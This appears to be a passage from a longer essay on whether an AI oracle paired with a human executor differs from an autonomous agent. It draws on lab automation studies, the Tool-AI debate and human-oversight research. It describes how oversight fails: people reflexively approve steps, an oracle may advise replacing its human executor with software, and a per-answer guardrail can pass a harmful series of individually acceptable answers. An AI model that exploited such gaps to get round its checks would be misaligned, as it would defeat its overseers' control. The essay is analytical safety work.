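A bad description is partly the oracle's fault if it could have asked for a better one. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent three current models the opening messages of four scripted patients. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest an emergency. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the first replies did so after the researchers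 added a short instruction to ask first. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The sample is tiny, with the same four cases repeated across three models, but the instruction got the models to ask before advising far more reliably than it brought out the decisive fact.

Patients often have the facts needed for a diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and an interview matched the final one in 66 cases.

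Myopic training makes this harder to fix, because a clarifying question helps only by improving the next answer. An oracle scored on how useful its current reply looks may learn to give advice immediately, unless the judge gives credit for asking. Non-myopic approval can supply that credit. For example, a doctor grading the first reply can see that a question about diabetes will matter later.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse a language model performs when it has to work through somebody else. In the paper's telephone-support tasks, a customer's mobile data might fail because of a setting on the phone, a setting in the company's database or both. The model either operated all the controls itself or had to tell a simulated customer what to press. Its success rate was around 20 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer. Another language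 model played the customer, and its mistakes probably account for part of the drop.

This loss has almost disappeared for newer models. In 2025 GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the support tasks through the simulated customer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. *Tau2 Telecom*, a page on the score-tracking site LLM Stats, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4. Even if these models operated all the controls themselves, they could score only about one percentage point higher at most. A good enough oracle can therefore compensate for an executor who knows little. But the simulated customer only had to follow instructions and report what the phone displayed, while a real customer may get bored, guess or press something else.

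### Lacking the skill

A person can understand an instruction perfectly and still fail to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks, without a teacher or a written procedure. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 could use the internet without language models.

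Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, completing 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate than people without them.

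Lack of skill was only part of the trouble, because the models often gave wrong specifics and participants were sometimes following bad instructions. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work by hand. The trial compared people with and without the oracle, and did not test a model controlling the equipment directly.

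Models helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer, where the answer is the finished product and the person has little left to get wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with access often came close to the accuracy of models working alone, or exceeded it. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the gap between the two results is only a rough measure of how much is lost in hands-on work.

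With skilled executors, a loop of this kind can work well. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of cloning DNA. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the reaction. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, which GPT-5 used to propose the next batch. An experimental cycle took one or two days. The prompts were fixed, and nobody steered the model beyond answering clarifying questions. By the end, the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many correct clones as before.

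The loop contributed less than this figure suggests. The reaction that GPT-5 developed over five rounds and 44 trials improved efficiency 2.6-fold. A change to the next stage, in which bacteria take up the DNA, improved it 36-fold and came from a single batch of 13 proposals made without any feedback. Most of the gain therefore needed only one consultation. Repeated consultation did help with the reaction, though. Many promising versions had smaller effects when the scientists retested them, and the best one that held up came from the fifth round.

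OpenAI adds that the fixed prompts kept GPT-5 exploring new ideas when it should sometimes have refined the good ones. A person helping with strategy might have noticed this and asked for refinements. The project excluded such help, so it measured a pair in which the scientists carried out GPT-5's ideas expertly but contributed no strategy.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, used a similar division of labour for drug discovery. *Robin* (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that proposes hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses the data, while the physical experiments happen in a laboratory outside the system. Robin proposed the drug ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, after tests showed that it was the most potent of the tested compounds at making retinal cells engulf material. This result in cells is still far from a treatment, and the study had no second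 executor for comparison. Like the cloning project, it shows that competent people can turn a model's proposals into results, but it doesn't show how much is lost when they do.

The principal can hire someone who has the necessary skill. The woman by the river can pay a biologist to count the fish, just as OpenAI relied on scientists to run reactions. A principal who lacks a skill therefore mostly needs money and knowledge of whom to hire, which the oracle can help with. An autonomous system with the same goal would also have to hire the biologist, unless it had a robot that could count fish in the river.

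### Being slow

Let $f$ be the executor's share of the time in one cycle of the loop, and give the oracle the rest. If the oracle becomes $a$ times as fast and the executor $b$ times as fast, the loop speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{a}+\dfrac{f}{b}}$$

Suppose the person takes 90% of the time in each cycle. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast oracle would make the loop only $1/0.9\approx1.11$ times as fast. An executor who works ten times as fast would make it $1/(0.1+0.09)\approx5.3$ times as fast.

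The river campaign is more extreme. It has 200 rounds in ten years, so each lasts about 18 days. If the oracle takes a minute per answer, replacing it with a perfect and instantaneous one would save three hours and twenty minutes over the decade.

Much of the time attributed to the executor may be spent waiting for outside events. Suppose the person's 90% of the cycle consists of 30% work and 60% waiting for salmon to return or for an official to reply. An executor who works ten times faster then reduces the cycle only to $0.1+0.03+0.6=0.73$ of its former length, a speed-up of 1.37. An autonomous agent would have to do the same waiting. The pair therefore loses little from the person's slowness in a licensing dispute, but almost everything in a market where prices change within microseconds.

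A slow executor can partly make up for the slowness by asking for more at a time, as the scientists did when they ran eight to ten reactions per round. Similarly, a busy client seeking advice might ask for a plan for the next six months instead of the next step. Larger steps weaken the protection that myopic training gives, so a slow executor has a reason to accept less protection.

### A machine in the person's place

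The cloning project compared human and robot executors directly. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that carried out protocols written in plain English. People and the robot both tested the best reaction from GPT-5's first round against the standard one. The people measured a 2.39-fold improvement and the robot a 2.13-fold improvement, or 89% as much. Either result would have shown GPT-5 that its reaction was better. But the robot's plates held only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the people's, so people were still much better executors for anyone who needed the clones themselves.

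In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the same model to a much larger automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks prepared and measured them. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the same work. The cheapest mixture cost \$422 per gram of protein, compared with \$698 for the previous best.

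| | Cloning reaction, run by people | Protein synthesis, run by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of proposals | 5 | 6 |
| Reactions or mixtures tested | 44 | 29,527 |
| Best result against the starting point or previous best | 2.6 times as efficient | 40% cheaper |

Robots made each round hundreds of times larger but hardly changed the number of rounds. The problems differ, so we can't use the results in the last row to judge which executor was better. Testing many candidates in each round suits mixtures, because thousands of them fit on plates. It would do little for the woman with the dam, because she has only one river and one regulator.

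People also did part of the work in the robot laboratory. They prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too much between identical samples, they changed the stock solutions, and later they improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the \$422 figure comes from those tests. The same mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' smallest wells, probably because less oxygen reached it there.

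By November 2026, a model could operate instruments made for people. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a robot arm at an ordinary laboratory bench. The model set a hot plate by turning the knob while a camera read the display, and it wrote its own program for an electrical instrument. In the longest test, a four-hour procedure, it made two samples of a conductive gel, with conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre. A handmade sample measured 0.71.

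The arm was no faster than a person. On the first attempt, the model and the arm needed more than 21 minutes to pour 20 grams of liquid into a cup, which most people could do in one minute. By the third run, with a different target and the cup moved, they needed under nine minutes, mainly because the model had stored its earlier programs and measurements and so had less to work out and program. A fresh copy without that store took 23 minutes on a pour that took ten minutes with the store. The woman's notes serve the same purpose for the pair.

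A machine can also describe the situation badly. During the gel procedure, the model recorded that the arm was holding a lid, but the camera frames showed the lid on the bench, and the arm had to grasp it again. Xu and colleagues had the model write down its estimate of the outcome after each step, before it checked the relevant instrument. A person could do the same by writing down the expected fish count before going to the river. Xu and colleagues still kept an operator beside the bench for refills, cable changes and anything out of the arm's reach.

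Other laboratories had reached a similar point by late 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the robot scientist Eve studied yeast with minimal human intervention at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Google ran a loop of design, experiment and revision on a liquid-handling robot. In one screening, its system wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement, then changed its design rules after a control experiment revealed the error. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese press report on the project, notes that researchers still reviewed the designs, checked the protocols and supervised the robot.

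Machines have taken over the repetitive handling in automated laboratories, and people have moved to preparation, repair and review. The title of Patrick Sisson's article in Scientific American reflects this division of labour: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). *LabCompiler* (2026) repairs unclear passages in a written protocol and then assigns each group of actions to a person or a machine according to what each can do. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably carry over to laboratory work.

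A human executor does worst relative to a machine on digital tasks. A program can read the state of a database exactly, carry out an instruction as written and report back in milliseconds. This removes most errors in describing the situation and carrying out the instruction, and nearly all the delay.

### Competition and the person in the loop

Gwern Branwen expects this advantage to push people out of decision-making. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast, and a rival without an overseer will beat it.

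A person can introduce errors as well as delay, and his history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, gives examples. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level won by letting programs propose moves and choosing well among them. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People still contributed, mostly by preparing openings in advance.

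Branwen accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the replacement, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. Practice in late 2026 mostly supports him for digital work, where the strongest systems already run as agents. The laboratories support him only partly, because their robots still needed people every day. Neither case closely resembles the river, where a regulator may listen to a resident of the valley and ignore a program. If so, removing the person would weaken the campaign.

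His other argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can always choose not to act, and it can also act when that helps. It can decide which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. An experiment that adapts to its own early results often needs far fewer samples than one with a fixed design.

The pair can get much of this advantage. An oracle can decide how long to think, or which part of a question to examine, within its own computation and without acting on the world. For an experiment, it can ask the woman to measure the sediment in three places and then use her results to choose a fourth, so the pair also adapts, but only at her pace. Branwen's argument also assumes that the agent looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Myopic training doesn't reward an oracle for the later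 benefits of a measurement, so the overseer has to approve of the measurement for its later use, just as with a clarifying question.

The protein project isn't clear evidence for Branwen, because it doesn't show how much GPT-5 gained from being able to act. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and tools for analysing data. But in the same round the team also gave it the paper with the previous best result and much more detailed measurements, and it was working with better DNA and cell extract.

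Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed the competitive argument in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumed that somebody had already built a safe and capable oracle, and gave five reasons to stop there:

- People can ask a weak oracle how to build a stronger one, or how to design a safe agent.
- Some more powerful and more dangerous design will always be available, so society has to agree to refuse one at some point, and it may as well do so at oracles.
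- Turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent takes more technical work than removing the restrictions from an agent.
- Auditors could check the rule that an AI may only "output pixels onto a screen" more easily than a rule about how cautious an agent must be.
- The arrangement may only need to last until people understand AI much better. Byrnes called this a cop-out with a kernel of truth.

In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Its arguments still deserve an answer, because they don't depend on the pair being as strong as an agent. His main argument was that people could agree to do without the stronger system. One commenter replied that keeping humans technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that an organisation profiting from each upgrade will always claim that the upgrade doesn't cross the forbidden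 line. Byrnes conceded that his argument would be moot if people couldn't reach such an agreement.

By late 2026 his proposal would mean withdrawing agents that people already use, which is harder than declining to build them. The technical barrier also looks low, and Byrnes himself had guessed that it was "probably not that high". OpenAI published GPT-5's work with human executors and its work with Ginkgo's robots less than two months apart. The team connected the model to the robots with a program that checked its designs and software that translated them into machine instructions. The robots, which were the hard part to build, already existed.

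His rule about pixels is better, because an inspector could check it. But it restricts only what the AI outputs. A program can read a screen as easily as a person can, so the rule would keep the AI an oracle but wouldn't stop a program from replacing the human executor. Keeping a person in the loop would require a second rule about who may act on the answers, and an auditor would have to inspect every user's computer to enforce it.

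### When the best advice is to build an agent

The oracle itself might suggest replacing the person. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that this follows from asking an AI for the best plan. A good plan makes full use of the client's resources, which include the AI writing the plan. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan might not be explicit about this. It might have somebody copy the AI's software into an agent, or arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

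In the comments, one reader objected that a tool with a limited task would finish and stop, as Google Maps does after displaying a route. Armstrong answered that the tool's suggestion could still be an agent, even if the tool stopped after making it. Others pointed out that no existing tool had turned itself into an agent, and that a planner has to represent itself as something it could use before it can produce such a plan. Armstrong accepted that his argument was clearest in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalises.

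The gap has narrowed somewhat since then. A planner no longer has to infer that AI systems can act, because its training data contain many examples of AI agents. The protein project also offers a mild example of Armstrong's point. In its notes, GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that it didn't have, so the team asked for a ranked list and bought those that were on sale. Several ended up in the best mixtures. The team followed the model's advice to expand its options because the advice was good.

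An oracle could recommend replacing the person with software even if it has no desire to be free. Suppose the woman asks for the next step and the oracle tells her to install a program that reads the river gauges every hour, sends the figures to the oracle and files whatever form it recommends. This may well be the best answer for her goal, since it removes errors in her reports and weeks of delay. A judge who considers only whether the step will help bring down the dam should give it the highest score. If the developers want a person to keep carrying out the answers, they have to tell the judge to score such steps lower, and so train the oracle to give advice that is worse for the dam campaign.

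## What checking each step can stop

Keeping a person in the loop makes the process slower and less accurate, but the woman by the river can refuse to bribe the regulator, whereas a scaffold without any filter would send the money. This helps only if she recognises the step she should refuse among the 200 she has to check.

### Why asking for reasons may not help

Yudkowsky discussed this problem in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He imagined the chess computer Deep Blue telling a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The player asks why, and the true answer is a search tree of billions of possible lines, each ending in a position that the program has scored. In his second example, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, and nobody can work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but that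 would mean carrying out the step before checking it.

After a dozen such answers, users may demand plans they can understand. Yudkowsky argued that this causes other problems, because the system then selects its explanations for their effect on the reader. If its score depends on the final outcome, a false explanation that leads the reader to a good outcome scores well. If its score depends on the reader's happiness, an explanation that persuades the reader to take drugs can score well. A myopic oracle is under similar pressure when a judge scores its explanations.

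Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure. The program computes the best policy and prints it with a fixed routine that does not optimise anything. It also answers questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" People study the output, adjust the program until the policy looks safe, and carry it out by other means. They automate more only after the program has reliably produced good policies.

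Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could do this, because someone or something has to decide which effects are worth mentioning. Suppose two plans would rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one would also destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't know the music matters may not mention the loss, and one that lists every consequence will never finish. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps already does something similar, since no driver could follow its calculations but the route on the screen shows the driver what matters. They did not settle whether this would carry over to far more capable systems.

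Yudkowsky also admitted that, despite thinking a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, he had not "made too much progress on saying it precisely". This is difficult partly because "approving" a step can mean three different things.

### Three checks

A person looking at a proposed step can ask:

1. Is this step acceptable in itself?
2. Do I see why it serves the goal?
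3. Do I accept where the whole sequence leads?

Deep Blue's pawn move passes the first check but fails the second. The bribe fails the first check, even though the woman can see how it would serve her goal.

A harmless business can pass the first two checks every time and still fail the third. Suppose a baker asks a myopic oracle each month for the step that would most increase her profit. It recommends dropping the rye loaf, which hardly sells, and serving coffee. Later it recommends buying frozen croissants, because the handmade ones lose money, and replacing the second oven with tables. When the night baker retires, it recommends having a wholesaler deliver the bread. Every step is legal and honest, and she can see from her accounts why each one makes sense. After two years her profit has doubled, but she runs a café and no longer bakes any bread, though she went into business because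 she loved baking it.

Nobody misled her. The oracle answered the question she asked, but she never told it that she wanted to keep baking, which seemed too obvious to mention. Each month she compared the proposal with the shop as earlier steps had left it, never with the shop she had started with. Refusing also became more expensive. Keeping the second oven would have meant giving up a few tables, but bringing it back would mean buying an oven, closing part of the café and hiring a baker.

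The third check therefore needs a forecast and a fixed point of comparison. The baker could have asked in the first month, "If I keep taking the most profitable step, what will this shop look like in two years?" A myopic oracle can answer that like any other question. But she would have had to think to ask it, and the forecast would have had to cover the baking, which is the same problem as with the music collection.

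### How people check in practice

Some of the clearest figures on checking single steps come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most single commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless, and people may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. Still, they object far more often when they can see what the steps are leading to.

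Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

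Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own files. The woman by the river also has about 18 days per step and must do the work herself, so she is less likely to approve a step by reflex. Her growing trust in the oracle may be a greater danger. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. An oracle that has been right 150 times probably deserves some trust, but its record is weak evidence of whether she will like where the campaign ends up.

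Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answers over-reliance, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) explains, but some people also reject advice that is much better than their own judgement. Both errors appear in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Richer ways of presenting the advice made people follow it more often whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell the difference.

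In the experiment, people rejected about two correct pieces of advice for every wrong one they stopped. If an oracle were wrong only once in a hundred steps and people refused at the same rates, they would reject about 71 good steps for every bad one they stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the bad step would ruin the campaign and the good ones are easy to replace. People would probably refuse less often as the oracle became more reliable, which would save good steps but let more of the bad ones through.

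Refusing may also require a person to admit that they don't know whether a step is right. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost never admitted to not knowing, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the advice but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them override the AI more often. This is mildly encouraging for the pair, since a principal usually cares how the campaign turns out.

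People already run such loops in their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest and received the exact wording, with instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending it. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. Users pushed back much less often than they accepted what Claude wrote. Some who had sent Claude's drafts later regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

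Fewer than one in a thousand conversations involved severe cases of people handing over personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. They also note that deferring to others is not harmful in itself. The woman loses nothing she values by letting the oracle decide how to count fish, but she might if it wrote all her letters to her neighbours.

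Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. If a developer used these ratings to score a myopic oracle, training could favour ready-made scripts over answers that help people work out what they want.

### Why a human presence is not a check

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human oversight into five categories. They illustrate the categories with a crash in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The river examples below are hypothetical.

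| Where the failure lies | In the Uber crash | What it could be in the river campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The software could not classify a pedestrian crossing the road there and took her for a vehicle or a bicycle | The oracle overlooks a side effect |
| The process | The driver's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact | A filing deadline leaves one evening to consider a step |
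| The interface | The set-up allowed the driver to watch a video | The answer gives a step without the reason |
| The person | The driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down | After 150 good steps, the woman skims the next one |
| Outside circumstances | The law held the driver liable and not the company | Donors have already paid for the next stage |

The Uber driver could only intervene in an otherwise automatic process. Chiodo and colleagues think that people in this position are especially prone to fatigue, habitual trust in the machine and a lack of courage to stop it. When the person and the machine have many exchanges, as in the river loop, the person has more power to intervene. But biases can build up from one decision to the next, and with so many exchanges it can be hard to see how little difference the person makes.

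*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concludes that overseers need to know what a system can and cannot do, see its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. The river loop meets the last three conditions unusually well, because nothing happens until the woman does it. The first is harder to meet. She consults the oracle because it knows more than she does, so she may not recognise a bad answer.

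A person can also carry out a machine's outputs without checking anything. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) studied people they call "echoborgs", who repeat aloud the words a chatbot feeds them through an earpiece. Practised speakers can do this within a few hundred milliseconds. In one experiment, the people talking to an echoborg did not know that a program was choosing the words, and the vast majority never suspected it. People who exchanged text with the chatbot usually suspected a machine. According to *The Body That Speaks*, a later review by the same researchers, the conversations lasted ten minutes, and people tended to explain the odd replies by supposing the speaker was acting or had a condition such as social anxiety.

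These experiments show that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a speaker is using any judgement. A regulator who hears the woman speak at the licence hearing will assume that she has considered her words, even if she is reading them from a screen. A law that requires a human executor would therefore not ensure that the executor checks anything. The experiments do not show how easily people give up their own judgement, because the speakers were following instructions.

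### Filters that check one answer at a time

Since an automatic check did so much better than Anthropic's testers, developers could give the first check to a program. The Scientist AI has such a filter, called a guardrail, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives its exact rule. People first define a harmful event $H$, for example that a town loses its drinking water. The Predictor then estimates the probability of $H$ twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the answer $q$ and once supposing that it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two:

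$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid c,\ \text{release } q)-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid c,\ \text{withhold})$$

Here $c$ is the context of the question, and $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose the probability that the town loses its water is 0.1% if the oracle gives no answer and 0.5% if it answers. Then $\Delta$ is about 1.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

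The event $H$ may be years away, so the guardrail can withhold an early step because of what that step would make possible later. The rule is based on the assumption that saying nothing is the safe option. That is reasonable when the advice is about a dam, but not when a patient needs emergency advice. According to the paper, such emergencies need a separate analysis.

A limit on each answer does not limit the risk of the whole campaign. Suppose the filter lets through any answer with at most a 0.5% risk of causing a disaster, and that all 200 answers carry exactly this risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

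$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. To keep the risk of the whole campaign at 0.5%, the filter would have to limit each answer to about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If the risks are not independent, the total could be almost anything. It stays at 0.5% if all the answers could only cause the same disaster in the same circumstances, and it reaches 100% if no two of the 200 possible disasters can happen together.

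Harm can also build up gradually. Suppose each answer multiplies the odds of $H$ by 1.05, while the guardrail blocks only answers that would multiply them by 1.06 or more. After 200 answers, the odds are about 17,000 times as high, and a one-in-a-million risk has become about 1.7%. The guardrail passes every answer because it compares each one with the situation the earlier answers created, just as the baker compared each proposal with her shop as it was that month. A filter that judges answers one at a time can therefore pass a series of answers whose combined effect it would have blocked.

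*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* recognises this gap and sets a separate limit on the added risk from the whole series of answers. It says that developers must check or assume that the series stays within this limit. One remedy is to give the scaffold a risk budget that shrinks with each answer it releases that adds to the risk. If the budget allowed the odds of $H$ to at most double, 14 answers like those above would use it up. The scaffold would then have to withhold any further answer that added to the risk, and the campaign might end in its first year.

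Claude Code's automatic check also counts the actions it blocks, and goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. A harmful series of actions that each pass the check would therefore never trigger this fallback.

### Asking a filter about the whole plan

The obvious reply is that the filter could make the third check too. Before each release, the scaffold could ask how likely $H$ is, given all the answers so far and those likely to follow. The guardrail's context may already include earlier questions. The oracle could also remain myopic, because the scaffold would store the history. To give a useful estimate, though, the filter would need to know a great deal:

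- every relevant answer the person has received, including answers from other accounts and other oracles
- which steps the person carried out, and what happened
- what the person is trying to achieve and will probably ask next
- which outcomes count as harm

The filter would learn much of this from the person's own reports. An honest person may leave things out by accident, and one with a harmful goal can leave them out deliberately or divide the questions among several oracles. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

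The filter must also be right about many steps. The paper's example is a chatbot that slowly damages its users' mental health, which requires the guardrail to misjudge many separate replies. If the guardrail has a 1% chance of misjudging each of 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and its errors are independent, the probability that it misjudges all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper gives this calculation only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, one false belief about how vulnerable people react could cause all 10,000 errors. A filter with a wrong model of how rivers carry sediment might likewise approve every step towards a flood.

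Even a filter with complete information about the baker's shop would have let her steps through, because turning a bakery into a café is not on any developer's list of harms. She could set the filter to warn her if the plan would end her baking, but she would have to do so before the second oven was gone.

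## Whether the pair is an agent, and whose goals it serves

The baker did not want a café, and the oracle had no stake in her shop, but over two years the two of them moved the shop towards becoming one. A rival could have predicted most of the changes by assuming that someone in the shop was maximising profit. The baker was an agent, but profit was only part of what she wanted, and the oracle only answered one question a month. If anything in the shop was an agent with the goal of profit, it was the baker and the oracle together.

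### Three pillars

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may be brilliant but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data is not, but it would be if somebody gave one class of answers twice the weight of another. A system also needs a lasting state to keep such a preference. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one pillar from an AI would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

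The river oracle has the intelligence, but it can only write answers, and it keeps nothing from one question to the next. It may have a trace of goal-directedness, because a judge marks some answers higher than others. The woman has a goal, some money and the use of her hands, but she knows little about dams. Together they have all three pillars, and her notes supply the lasting state. So when developers remove a pillar from the AI, the person using it can still supply that pillar.

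She also does work that a scaffold would otherwise do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a language model, which produces plans and requests, from the scaffold, the software that stores memories, carries out requests and decides when to stop. The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how developers build the scaffold. A human who keeps careless notes could presumably make a good oracle unreliable in the same way.

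### A test with ice and cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slides to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

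$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and by going left with probability 0.30. Now suppose somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass together. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not.

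Suppose the regulator stops reading fish counts. If the woman's question doesn't mention this, the oracle will keep recommending them, because its rule for turning questions into answers is fixed. The pair still adapts, because she reports that nobody read the last count and the oracle takes this into account in its next answer. If we include the oracle's training, whether its rule also adapts depends on the judge. A judge who has heard that the regulator stopped reading fish counts will mark them down in the next training run, but otherwise the judge will keep approving them, however many campaigns fail.

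*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt. If a system learns of each change to its surroundings, across a wide range of changes, and still chooses almost as well as possible every time, then its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its goal. The theorem covers single decisions that do not alter the surroundings, so it does not apply directly to a ten-year campaign. It also does not establish where the model is stored. In the pair, most of the model could be in the oracle's network and the rest in a notebook, with the goal in neither.

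### Beliefs, desires and groups

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting how something will behave by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. On this view, something is an agent if the assumption makes it easier to predict. Levine thinks the stance is useless for calculators but increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

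A lawyer for the dam's owner could apply the stance to the campaign. If the lawyer considered only what the woman wants and knows, she would expect clumsy letters and missed deadlines. She would predict better by combining the woman's desire with an expert's beliefs, which means treating the pair as a single agent. The stance gives her little reason to attribute a desire about the dam to the oracle, because the same oracle would help her just as readily if she asked how to keep the dam.

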